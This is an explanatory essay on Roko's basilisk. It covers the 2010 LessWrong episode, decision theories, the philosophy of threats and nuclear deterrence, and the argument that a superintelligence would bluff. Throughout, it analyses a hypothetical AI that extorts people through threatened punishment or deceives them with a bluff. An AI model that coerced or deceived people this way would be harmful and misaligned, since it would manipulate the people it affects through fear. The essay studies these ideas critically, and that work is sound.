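# Would a superintelligence bluff? Threats that are never carried out, and acausal deterrence

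## The threat attributed to a future superintelligence

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. The punishment comes too late to change what those people did, but it is supposed to work as a deterrent because people who foresee it will help to escape it. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk of legend, a reptile whose glance kills, because, according to the argument, merely hearing of the idea puts a person at risk.

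The threatener is the agent that wants something done and that others believe will punish refusal. The target is the agent that must choose whether to comply. In the basilisk, the threatener is a machine that nobody has built, and the target is a person alive now. The idea has frightened some readers, although most people who examined it when it first appeared rejected it.

### Roko's post and its reception

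A user called Roko published the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. According to LessWrong's page on the episode, Roko drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, and his coherent extrapolated volition, a hypothetical procedure by which a machine could pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. A machine that followed this procedure would be benevolent, and it would want to exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punish "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers to the survival of humanity) and who had given less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about this argument would be the most likely targets, because they had the best chance of reproducing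 the machine's reasoning.

Roko called the arrangement unjust and took it as a reason never to build a machine of that design. Later retellings often reverse this conclusion and present the argument as an appeal for donations to AI research.

LessWrong's page reduces the scheme to two agents, Alice, who lives first, and Bob, who lives later. Bob is a program that produces things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's program exactly and is certain that he will one day exist, so she knows today what will follow from either choice. Bob has sent her nothing, so the pressure she feels comes entirely from her own reasoning about him. Much of the argument depends on her exact knowledge of the program and her certainty that it will run, but no living person has the program of a future superintelligence.

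Other LessWrong users mostly rejected the post. They usually objected that a machine that already existed would see punishing past decisions as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky answered Roko angrily, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the site for several years. Outsiders commonly took the ban as proof that he and his readers believed the argument. Yudkowsky later explained the ban differently, saying that he thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong but feared some variant might survive the objections, and that he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had nightmares about it.

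The ban drew attention to the subject and kept the people who could have explained the argument's faults from doing so. For some years the main public account was a RationalWiki page whose editors had misread Roko's purpose. In 2014 Slate called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. According to LessWrong's page, writers who described the site's users as believers offered no evidence beyond the moderation. Some people are distressed by the idea, though. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong user Raemon wrote that about once a month the site's moderators meet a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something like it. Someone would often explain to these users why they need not worry, and they would reply with a special case that the explanation had left out.

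### The prisoner's dilemma

Could Bob have any reason to punish Alice once she had refused? That depends on how Bob makes decisions, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make them. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual place to start. Two players each choose, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in LessWrong's example are these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
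|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You $0, other $15 |
| **You defect** | You $15, other $0 | $1 each |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. It pays $15 rather than $10 if the other cooperates, and $1 rather than nothing if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get $1 each, when both could have had $10. Over many rounds, each could reward or punish the other's earlier moves, but in the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can.

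Now suppose the other player is an exact copy. The copies will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best physical effects. A player who follows it reasons that nothing done in one room affects the other, and that defecting pays more whichever move the copy makes, so both copies defect and get $1 each.

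Under evidential decision theory, a player chooses the act they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. Learning that they had cooperated would tell them that their copy had too, so they cooperate. Under logical decision theories, which include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, a player chooses as if setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs or anyone predicts it. The same procedure runs in both rooms, so the player compares "we both cooperate" with "we both defect", and cooperates.

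Cooperation can be the better choice even if the players do not match perfectly. If the other player makes the same move with probability p, cooperation is worth 10p dollars on average and defection is worth 15 − 14p, so cooperation is worth more when p exceeds 0.625. Below that figure, the evidential and logical reasoners defect as well, so a vague resemblance between two minds is not enough to make them cooperate.

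### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem that replaces the copy with a predictor, an agent that forms accurate beliefs about what another agent will decide. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the usual form. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the player to take only that box. She has left by the time the player chooses, and the contents will not change.

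Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the causal reasoner does at this stage changes q, so one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and both boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more. The causal reasoner therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor usually foresees this choice. Evidential and logical reasoners let the probability vary with the choice. For them, one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while both are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. They take one box and usually leave with the million. Because the million is so much larger than the $1,000, they would take one box even with a very poor predictor, as long as its accuracy exceeded 50.05%.

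Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the problem just rewards irrational people, as would a game that paid only people who chose by alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects, not to how the player arrives at it. The dispute is unresolved, and LessWrong's page describes causal decision theory as the most popular view among specialists.

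Evidential and logical reasoners have agreed so far, but for different reasons, and they disagree in a medical example. In it, a hidden lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The evidential reasoner gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. The logical reasoner smokes because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so a different decision would not change it.

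A predictor contains a model of the player. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and that model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, both must show 7336. A threat from the future needs the same kind of link, so Alice's picture of Bob must track what Bob's program does. If Alice's fear matched Bob's conduct only by coincidence, Bob's decision to punish would have no bearing on what she had feared.

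### Punishing after the fact

Roko's scenario requires more than cooperation with a copy, because Bob must be willing to accept a loss after the choice he wanted to influence has already been made. Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, tests a similar willingness. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride to the city if the traveller will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the bargain, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. The problem is whether the traveller should pay once safe in the city.

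A causal reasoner refuses to pay after the rescue because paying then gains nothing. An evidential reasoner also refuses because, given that the rescue has already happened, paying would only be evidence of being $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver can tell, so the driver leaves them in the desert. The logical reasoner pays because the procedure that makes the decision at the cash machine is the same one the driver assessed in the desert.

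Bob is in the traveller's position, with a punishment in place of the payment. Alice has kept her money, and Bob now exists. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he has nothing to gain from harming her, and Alice, who has read his program, could see in advance that he would leave her alone. The same is true if he follows evidential decision theory and knows that she refused. Only a Bob who follows logical decision theory can treat his decision as bearing on what she did, because her reading of his program already reflected that decision.

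| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Hidden lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Traveller, safe in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| Bob, after Alice has refused | Do nothing | Do nothing | Punish only if a policy of punishing makes refusal less likely |

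The condition in the last cell is demanding. The traveller pays after the bargain has worked, but Bob would have to carry out the punishment after his threat had failed. He has a reason to do so only if people refuse less often when he would punish them than when he wouldn't. If Alice would refuse whatever his program contains, he gains nothing by punishing her.

A machine that began with causal decision theory would not become this kind of threatener by improving itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal reasoner that expected to meet predictors would want to change how it makes decisions, but only for dilemmas in which the prediction had not yet been made. It would go on reasoning causally about the rest. It might well make a commitment, which binds an agent to a later action even if that action will then be against its interest. But by its own reasoning, the commitment could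 not influence people who had made up their minds before it existed.

Logical decision theories are also unfinished. To use one, an agent has to work out what else would be different if its own procedure gave a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. So nobody can use such a theory to predict, from a description of a future superintelligence, whom it would punish, if anyone.

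### What "acausal" means

Bob's influence over Alice is acausal, meaning that it works through Alice's reasoning about Bob, without any signal or physical effect passing from Bob to Alice.

The word "acausal" is most familiar from discussions of trade. In acausal trade, as LessWrong's page on the subject defines it, two agents each work out what the other would want and do it, and both end up better off, even though they may have no means of contact. They cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Each cooperates because it knows that the other can predict its behaviour very well. The page includes an asymmetrical example in which one agent lives in the other's future, as is the case with Alice and Bob.

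Other writers define acausal trade more narrowly. *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, limits the term to agents that cannot affect or communicate with each other at all. A LessWrong post, *“Fully” acausal trade*, separates two versions of the dilemma against a copy. In the first, the copy is in the next room, and the players will interact after they choose. Only the second version, in which the copy is in another universe and the players never interact, counts as "fully" acausal. One commenter went further and argued that the next-room case is mostly not acausal, because the prospect of a real meeting is the main factor.

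A future AI on Earth does not meet the strict definition, because people today can affect it by funding, building or opposing it. They also leave records that it could consult before deciding whom to punish. The target can therefore causally affect the threatener, but the threatener cannot causally affect the target. Two minds in separate universes can only guess at each other's existence. An objection based on this ignorance is much weaker when applied to a machine with access to records, but it still applies fully to the target, who cannot inspect a machine that does not exist yet.

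Some versions of the fear involve no acausal reasoning. If a group of people set out to build a machine that would harm everyone who had not joined them, the danger would depend on their intentions and their chance of success, and others could judge it like any threat from people who want a weapon. In Roko's argument, no human has to want the punishment. The machine chooses it on its own, because people's expectation of it was useful to the machine.

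But any effect that expectation had on people came before the machine existed. Alice could be sure that the punishment would follow only because she had Bob's program in front of her, and people thinking about a real superintelligence have no such program to examine. Would a superintelligence gain if people believed in the punishment but it never punished anyone? And could the people it threatened tell this bluff from a real threat?

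## What separates a real threat from a bluff

To threaten someone is to want something from them and lead them to expect harm if they refuse. Executing the threat means carrying out the punishment after a refusal. A threat is real if the threatener's policy is to punish refusal, and a bluff if the policy is not to. An agent's policy covers what it would do in every situation that might arise, including those that never do, so a threat can be real even if the target never refuses and is never punished.

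Four quantities describe what is at stake. B is what the threatener gains if the target complies, and E is what it loses by carrying out the punishment. D is what the target loses by complying, and H is what it loses if punished. H must be larger than D, or the target would rather take the punishment. E must be larger than zero. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a statement a threat only if the punishment would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse for the listener alone. A landlord who says she will let the flat to somebody else unless the tenant signs by Friday is giving a warning, since she loses nothing by doing so. People have more reason to doubt a threat than a warning, because the threatener would lose something by carrying it out.

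### The four cases

Suppose B = 100, E = 1, D = 100 and H = 1,000, in whatever units the two sides care about. Punishing the target harms the threatener very little and the target a great deal. Without a threat, each side would have 0.

| | Target complies | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat** | Threatener +100, target −100 | Threatener −1, target −1,000 |
| **Bluff** | Threatener +100, target −100 | Threatener 0, target 0 |

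When the target complies, the two rows are identical. The threatener has gained 100 and the target has lost 100, and nobody could tell from the outcome whether the threatener would have punished a refusal. The real threat cost its maker no more than the bluff would have done, because E falls due only after a refusal. (This assumes that a bluffer has to keep up the same equipment for show. One who could do without it would save some money.)

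A threat that is never carried out may still have been real. Punishment follows only when someone defies a real threat, so its absence can mean either that a real threat worked or that the threat was a bluff. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) remarked that the intention behind a real threat is strange because, if it serves its purpose, it prevents the act intended. A government that has kept nuclear missiles for decades without firing one may have meant its threat and succeeded, or it may have been bluffing and nobody tested it.

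The target can find out whether a threat is real only by refusing, and it loses 1,000 if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff. If the target thinks punishment would follow with probability p, it expects to lose 1,000p by refusing. Complying would lose it 100, so refusing is better whenever p is below 0.1. The threatener's actual policy affects this choice only to the extent that it affects the target's estimate of p.

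McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, distinguishes a leader who is bluffing, and so intends not to carry out the threat, from one who has not decided whether to carry it out. A threatener might also sincerely intend to punish and then relent when the moment came. Such a threat still counts as a bluff here, because the definition depends on what the threatener would have done.

### Working backwards from a refusal

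Game theorists work out what a threatener would do by starting at the last decision and reasoning back to the first. If the target has refused, the threatener can punish and lose 1, or do nothing and lose nothing. It won't get the 100 it wanted either way, so it does nothing. One step earlier, the target, who knows the payoffs, expects to lose nothing by refusing and 100 by complying, so it refuses and the threatener gets nothing.

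This result holds even if punishment uses very few resources. If E were a thousandth of a unit, the threatener would still do better to keep it. Raising B doesn't change this, because the refusal has already put B out of reach, and raising H only increases the harm to someone else.

Another pair of plans looks stable. The threatener plans to punish any refusal, and the target plans to comply. Neither side would gain by changing only its own plan, because the target would lose 1,000 instead of 100, and the threatener already gets its 100 without having to punish. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. This one lasts only because the target never tests the threatener's plan by refusing. If it did, the threatener would rather not carry out the punishment.

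The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which rules such plans out. A subgame is a part of a game, from some point to the end, that can be treated as a game itself. Under Selten's standard, the players' plans must form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. After a refusal, the only decision left is whether to punish, and punishing is the worse option, so the only outcome that meets the standard is refusal without punishment.

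In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier describes two farmers who share a lane to the public road and the work of maintaining it. The owner of the farther farm decides to stop helping, reasoning that the nearer farmer will have to maintain the shared stretch anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall apart. But his neighbour knows that he would rather do all the work himself than have no usable lane.

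The argument assumes that after a refusal the threatener considers only the future effects of its choice, as a causal reasoner does. A logical reasoner, like the traveller who pays the driver, instead asks which policy would have been best. The argument also assumes that the payoffs include everything the threatener cares about. If the threatener enjoyed revenge enough, E would be negative and its threat would be a warning.

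### Commitment

The standard answer comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threatener can make its threat credible by committing beforehand to carry it out. In Kavka's summary, Schelling showed that someone who wants to deter others may do better by being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information.

In the numerical game, the threatener can gain by giving up its option to relent. Before the target chooses, the threatener hands the punishment over to a machine that automatically punishes any refusal and that nobody can switch off. The target now loses 1,000 if it refuses and 100 if it complies, so it complies and the threatener gains 100.

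The threatener could also keep the freedom to relent but attach a penalty to using it. Suppose it deposits 5 units with a third party, who will keep them if the target refuses and the threatener fails to punish. After a refusal, the threatener would lose 1 unit by punishing and 5 by relenting, so it would punish. The target can work this out and complies. The same backward reasoning that showed the original threat was not credible now shows that it is, because the deposit has changed the payoffs.

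Conflict theorists also considered delegating the punishment to people known to be eager to inflict it. Kavka adds that the threatener could make itself eager to inflict it. A small country may deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

Targets can use the same trick. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) retells Schelling's case of a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats will no longer work on him and has little reason to stay.

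A committed threatener loses E and gains nothing if the target refuses anyway, perhaps because the target never learned of the machine or could not check it. The commitment must also exist before the target decides, but an AI that nobody has built cannot have set up a machine or paid a deposit. In Roko's argument, the AI's way of making decisions has to provide the commitment instead.

### Forming the intention to retaliate

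Philosophers writing about nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s asked whether a threatener could commit itself to retaliating just by deciding to, without any device. One important difference from the numerical game is that nuclear retaliation would have done enormous harm, mostly to innocent people.

Kavka imagines a nation whose only reliable protection against a rival superpower is the threat of nuclear retaliation. If the nation bluffed, spies or leaks would probably expose it. But if the rival destroyed the nation in a surprise attack, retaliating would kill many millions of civilians and might add enough fallout to end the human race. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. In such a situation, the defender probably has to intend to retaliate to prevent a terrible wrong, and the intention would very probably work. The threatened harm is at most about as large as the harm it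 prevents, and the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if deterrence failed.

Kavka argues that in such a situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. This contradicts a principle most moralists had taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used that principle to condemn nuclear deterrence altogether. Kavka replies that the principle is plausible because intentions normally affect the world only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also affects what the other side does, and that effect can be overwhelmingly good.

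But he also concludes that a fully rational and good defender could not form the intention to retaliate, even by making a determined vow. A rational intention has to rest on the agent's reasons for the act, and this agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating.

Kavka later isolated this difficulty in his toxin puzzle, which Gauthier recounts. A wealthy scholar who is very good at judging intentions offers someone a million dollars. He will pay at midnight if he believes they intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make them miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar pays for the intention alone, so by morning they have nothing to gain from drinking. Kavka thought drinking would be irrational. A rational person who foresees this will have trouble forming the intention, however much they want the money.

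A defender who cannot decide to retaliate might try to become someone who would, for example through re-education that left them caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that in some cases a good person ought to try to corrupt themselves in this way. Against the objection that bluffing would be easier, he grants that deterrence depends only on what the other side believes, that bluffing is usually promising, and that special deterrent situations are therefore rare. His best reply is that the defender can bluff while trying to acquire the intention, and keep bluffing if the attempt fails. When the stakes are high enough, even a small improvement in the chance of deterrence makes the attempt worthwhile. However, a defender who succeeds in acquiring the intention might one day carry out the massacre.

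### Whether carrying out a failed threat can be rational

Gauthier claimed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that retaliation itself could be rational. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), it starts from cases where an agent does best by intending an act but not by performing it. Forming the intention is rational because it serves the agent's interests, and Gauthier held that acting on it is then rational too. So a threatener whose threat has failed should still carry it out if it was worth making, given what they knew at the time. On the usual view, a rational person can't make a sincere threat even when one would protect them, and Gauthier thought that a theory of rationality should not handicap the people who follow it.

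David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka. Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the action it required. Lewis answered that forming an intention and later retaliating are different acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. He also saw some merit in Gauthier's view, because implanting an intention in yourself requires implanting a desire that would move you to fulfil it, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. Lewis thought this made retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would clash with all your others. The point matters more for an agent that can rewrite its own goals, because it could give itself a wish to punish so strong that it would no longer lose by punishing.

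The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed the retaliation. In that case the commitment makes the threat credible, and the argument about whether retaliating is rational adds nothing.

Parfit attacked the inference that an act is rational because it follows from a useful disposition. He imagines people who are transparent, so they cannot deceive one another, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves unless they acquire one of two dispositions. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats even at a loss, because everyone would believe the threats. Others could defend themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who always ignore threats even at a loss. A threat-fulfiller who knew this would have no reason to threaten them.

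Parfit imagines two men on a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller who has used a bomb to make the other his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. Later, the threat-fulfiller forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the other man gives him a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit agrees that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, since this was very likely to end the slavery at little risk. But he says that refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because the man knew that it would kill him and help nobody.

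Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He gave up this position in *Assure and Threaten*, and also withdrew his defence of deterrence in its original form. He now argued that when a threat fails, the threatener learns that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked at the time. Promises differ because they have to be kept only after the arrangement has worked. If one farmer helps with a neighbour's harvest in return for later help with his own, the neighbour who keeps his word is still better off than if he had never given it. Someone who carries out a single failed threat is worse off than if they had never made it, so Gauthier concluded that a rational agent would not carry it out and could not sincerely make it.

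Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a general policy. A firm that retaliates whenever competitors cut prices may lose money on one occasion but can still be better off than it would have been without the policy. Suppose a threatener plays the numerical game ten times, gaining 100 from each of the nine targets that comply and losing 1 by punishing the one that refuses. It ends with 899, where it would have had nothing if it had never threatened anyone, so Gauthier's test permits the punishment. If it lost 10,000 by punishing, the policy would leave it 9,100 worse off, and the test would forbid the punishment. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring disaster on the threatener, and holds that no rational agent can sincerely make one. He adds that threat policies may benefit threateners only because some people are less than fully rational, and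 that among fully rational people threats might be altogether irrational.

Parfit was still not convinced, and in a 2001 article he changed the island story. In the new version, the man's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life, and a rescue party has just landed. If he gives up the coconut, he will be free within the hour. If past benefits can justify acting on a disposition, he should still refuse and die. Parfit thinks this is absurd, because the man keeps the earlier benefit whatever he does now. The same objection applies to the ten threats. The threatener already has its 900, and punishing the tenth target would only reduce that to 899.

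Parfit holds that it could be rational to become a threat-fulfiller, whose threats are real even though carrying them out would be irrational. The backward argument therefore doesn't prove that every threat is a bluff, since it applies to threateners who stay rational at every step. Parfit adds that it would be better still to appear to have this disposition while remaining prudent. His islanders cannot do this because they are transparent, but a threatener who could hide its policy would not need to change it.

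### Whether retaliation would have been pointless

Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. It arises only if the retaliator knows that retaliating would achieve nothing, and Lewis argued that nobody could know this in the middle of a nuclear war. A president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive, or whether a counterattack might destroy unfired missiles or stop the war. A counterattack might be the best gamble available. A government could therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, retaliation was right, and Lewis believed this intention was frightening enough to deter anyone.

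Kavka and Kenny replied that this threat must depend on a worse one. To keep a limited war from growing, each side has to threaten an all-out attack in answer to an all-out attack, and carrying out that threat could only be revenge. Lewis agreed that such a response could never be right but denied that deterrence needed it. The United States did have plans for massive attacks, but he argued that having a plan does not show an intention to follow it, and that the plans frightened the enemy anyway. A more recent Hudson Institute article, *Nuclear Ethics*, discusses proposed rules against nuclear retaliation where a conventional weapon would suffice, where civilian damage would be widespread or where the response would be disproportionate. It warns that adversaries might take some such limits as a sign that the United States was close to bluffing.

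Lewis's solution depends on the retaliator not knowing whether retaliation could still save something. Bob knows that Alice refused and that punishing her would save nothing, so the paradox that Lewis dismissed for nuclear war fully applies to him.

### Whether a nuclear deterrent could be a secret bluff

If retaliation would be wrong and deterrence requires only that the enemy believe the threat, a government might keep its missiles and privately resolve never to fire them. The lawyer John Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the theologian Germain Grisez rejected this idea in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They held that the Western powers' threats to destroy cities expressed a standing intention to kill innocent people, and they called for immediate nuclear disarmament even if the Soviet Union kept its weapons. They compared deterrence to taking a hostage during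 a bank robbery. The robber does not want to kill anyone and hopes the guards will not attack, but he intends to kill the hostage if they do.

In *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, Hanink reports an argument that nuclear deterrence is not a bluff. Deterrence is a social act, in which tens of thousands of people prepare to carry out the threat and many more support it politically, so at most a select few could be bluffing. The argument also relies on public statements, such as President Eisenhower's recollection that he had firmly intended to launch the bombers if a general attack came. Such statements are weaker evidence, since a bluffing president would also have had good reason to make them.

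McMahan explains why the bluff could not extend further down the chain of command. If officers at every level were bluffing, an adversary would soon find out, so the military has to choose and train people who will fire when ordered. Politicians in a democracy also could not run for office on a promise to bluff. McMahan believes that there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but that the argument from wrongful intention is not one of them. He argues that if intending to use the weapons were absolutely forbidden, running a deterrent that kept the peace would be just as wrong as using them, which he finds absurd.

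These arguments show that many people in a nuclear state must be willing to fire, but not that the state would fire. If only the president can give the order and the president has secretly decided never to give it, the officers' willingness makes no difference, and the threat is a bluff that almost everyone involved believes to be real. A wider bluff is harder because more people would have to share the secret. Kavka likewise says that groups that decide collectively would find it hard to bluff. A single machine that controlled its own means of punishment would have no officers to train and no voters to persuade, so this part of the nuclear debate gives no reason to think it couldn't bluff.

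## The argument that a superintelligence would only bluff

The argument that a superintelligence would bluff comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A machine that wanted help from people in its past would gain from their belief that it punishes refusal, whether or not it ever punished anyone. It would have a reason to carry out the punishment only if people's choices depended on what it would really do, and people know far too little about superintelligences for that. In full, the argument has five premises:

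1. Carrying out the punishment costs the machine resources.
2. The machine gains from the target's belief in the punishment, not from the punishment itself.
3. So punishing is worth its cost only if the target's choice depends on whether the machine would really punish.
4. A human cannot model a superintelligence well enough for their choice to depend on this.
5. The superintelligence knows that.

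The conclusion is that the machine would not punish people who had refused to help it.

### How the argument developed

Premise 3, the oldest, dates to the angry comment Yudkowsky left under Roko's post in 2010. He wrote that a superintelligence could have a motive to follow through on blackmail only if its target had thought about it in "sufficient detail". He warned readers not to think about distant blackmailers that closely, and said he was banning the post partly so that nobody would supply the motive. But he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough to succeed, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

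Yudkowsky introduced bluffing into the argument in a 2014 Reddit statement, which Raemon later reproduced in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. He said that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe its threat without it having to use any resources to carry it out. He had earlier warned against thinking about such blackmail in detail, but now said that, as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves a target, even if they were deliberately trying to. He also said he was withholding further objections in case this one had a flaw. Nobody else can assess objections he has not published, so the argument has to stand without them.

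Raemon tried to convey how much a target would need to know. "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for absurdly complicated thinking, but Raemon uses it literally, to mean a mind that can use the energy of 100 billion stars for computation. Simulating an AI closely enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it might not take a whole galaxy, but Raemon thinks it would take at least a brain the size of a planet. A person who vaguely imagines a future AI is not simulating it that closely. These sizes are guesses, and Raemon gives no calculation for them.

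Later, another LessWrong user asked whether there was a single clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion. One of the answers contains all five premises. According to this answer, the superintelligence does best by tricking people into expecting punishment and then not carrying it out. It would have a reason to punish someone only if that person's choice depended on whether it would follow through, and if it were highly confident of that dependence. This dependence, called entanglement, is the degree to which the target's choice varies with what the threatener would really do, not merely with what the target imagines.

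The answer also suggests how worried readers can judge their own case. Thinking about a superintelligence in enough detail would mean doing mathematics or working through a specific design for it. The calculation would have to include the machine's estimate of how well the person could model it, and whether the person could tell that it had made that estimate. Someone who has only reasoned about the idea in words has not come close to doing this, and the machine would know that. The earlier texts had left the claim that the machine would know, premise 5, unstated.

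### Why "the future cannot cause the past" is not enough

Roko's first critics usually argued that punishing people for past decisions would be a waste. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the threat, but he thought it was decisive only for a machine that follows causal decision theory.

By the same reasoning, a player should defect against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, a conclusion many people reject. A machine that also rejected it could, on the same grounds, have a reason to punish a decision already made. Yudkowsky observed that most challenges to mutual defection by implication also challenge the short argument. He had proposed one of those challenges himself, so he could hardly base his case on causal decision theory.

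According to the bluff argument, even a machine that follows a logical decision theory has no more reason to punish than a causal reasoner unless someone's choice was entangled with its policy. Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock's move is the same whatever the reasoner does, so a logical reasoner defects and, with the payoffs used earlier, gets $15 instead of $10. Soares makes the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills both boxes without predicting anything. A logical reasoner takes both boxes in this version, though it would take only one from a real predictor.

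A frightened person who would comply no matter what the machine's program contained is like that rock, so the machine would gain nothing from them by having a policy of actually punishing refusal.

The two arguments therefore apply to different kinds of superintelligence. A causal reasoner would not punish, because the past is fixed, and a logical reasoner would not punish, because nobody's past choice depended on its policy. Since nobody knows how a superintelligence would make decisions, it helps to have an argument for each.

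### Bluffing as defection

Yudkowsky explained the machine's preference for bluffing by comparing it with the prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by defecting while the other player cooperates in the belief that both will. Anyone who expects this will not cooperate, so two players can cooperate with confidence only if each knows very well how the other decides.

In the basilisk, the target "cooperates" by complying with the threat. The machine "cooperates" by punishing people who refuse, and "defects" by letting people believe in the punishment without using any resources to carry it out. Punishment counts as cooperation only in the sense that, like cooperating, it is a sacrifice that the other side relied on when making its own choice. Complying makes sense only if the target has strong grounds for thinking that the machine will not defect.

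The comparison is imperfect in two ways, and one of them strengthens Yudkowsky's case. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma want to read each other's programs and to reveal their own, because this lets them get $10 each instead of $1. The target of a threat has no such reason to read the machine, because it can refuse a bluff without loss but loses whether it gives in to a real threat or refuses. Being able to recognise a real threat could only give the machine a reason to make one. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to such trouble to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats, and doubted that a human could manage it anyway.

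The other difference is that the temptation to defect is weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays $5 or $1 more. A bluff saves the machine money only on people who refuse. Suppose that 100 people hear of the threat, 60 comply and 40 refuse. If the machine gains 100 from each person who complies and each punishment costs it 1, it ends up with 5,960 if it is sincere and 6,000 if it bluffs. Bluffing is better by 40, provided that the same 60 people comply either way.

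### Doubts about the premises

The user who had asked for a clear reason not to worry went through the replies one by one in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, and concluded that none was decisive. The post is alarming in tone, and its writer was plainly frightened, but it contains the most direct challenges to two of the premises.

One concerns the resources needed to punish. The post suggests that a machine could keep these very low by punishing in only a small, randomly chosen share of the possible worlds in which it exists. But a rarer punishment is a weaker deterrent. With the numbers used earlier, the machine would have to punish at least one refusal in ten, unless it made the punishment harsher. Punishing would also always take some resources, however few, so a machine whose punishments had influenced nobody would do better without them.

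Premise 2 would fail if the machine enjoyed punishing people or wanted to impress onlookers. A machine that enjoyed revenge would be giving what Parfit calls a warning, and the bluff argument does not apply to warnings. However, Roko's scenario gives no reason to expect the machine to enjoy revenge, because it punishes people only to influence them. Making an example of someone could influence living people who saw it happen. That would be ordinary deterrence, useful only if the machine still needed those people's obedience and had no easier way to get it.

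A reader raised the main doubt about premise 3 in a comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. The reader asked why the AI couldn't reason that punishing people slightly increases the chance that they will cooperate, and that this is worth the resources. The arithmetic supports this objection. If being sincere won the AI just one more person out of the 100, it would gain another 100 units and have only 39 refusals to punish, which would leave it better off than a bluffing AI. So premise 3 must not be taken to require a strong dependence, since a slight one may be enough when punishment takes few resources.

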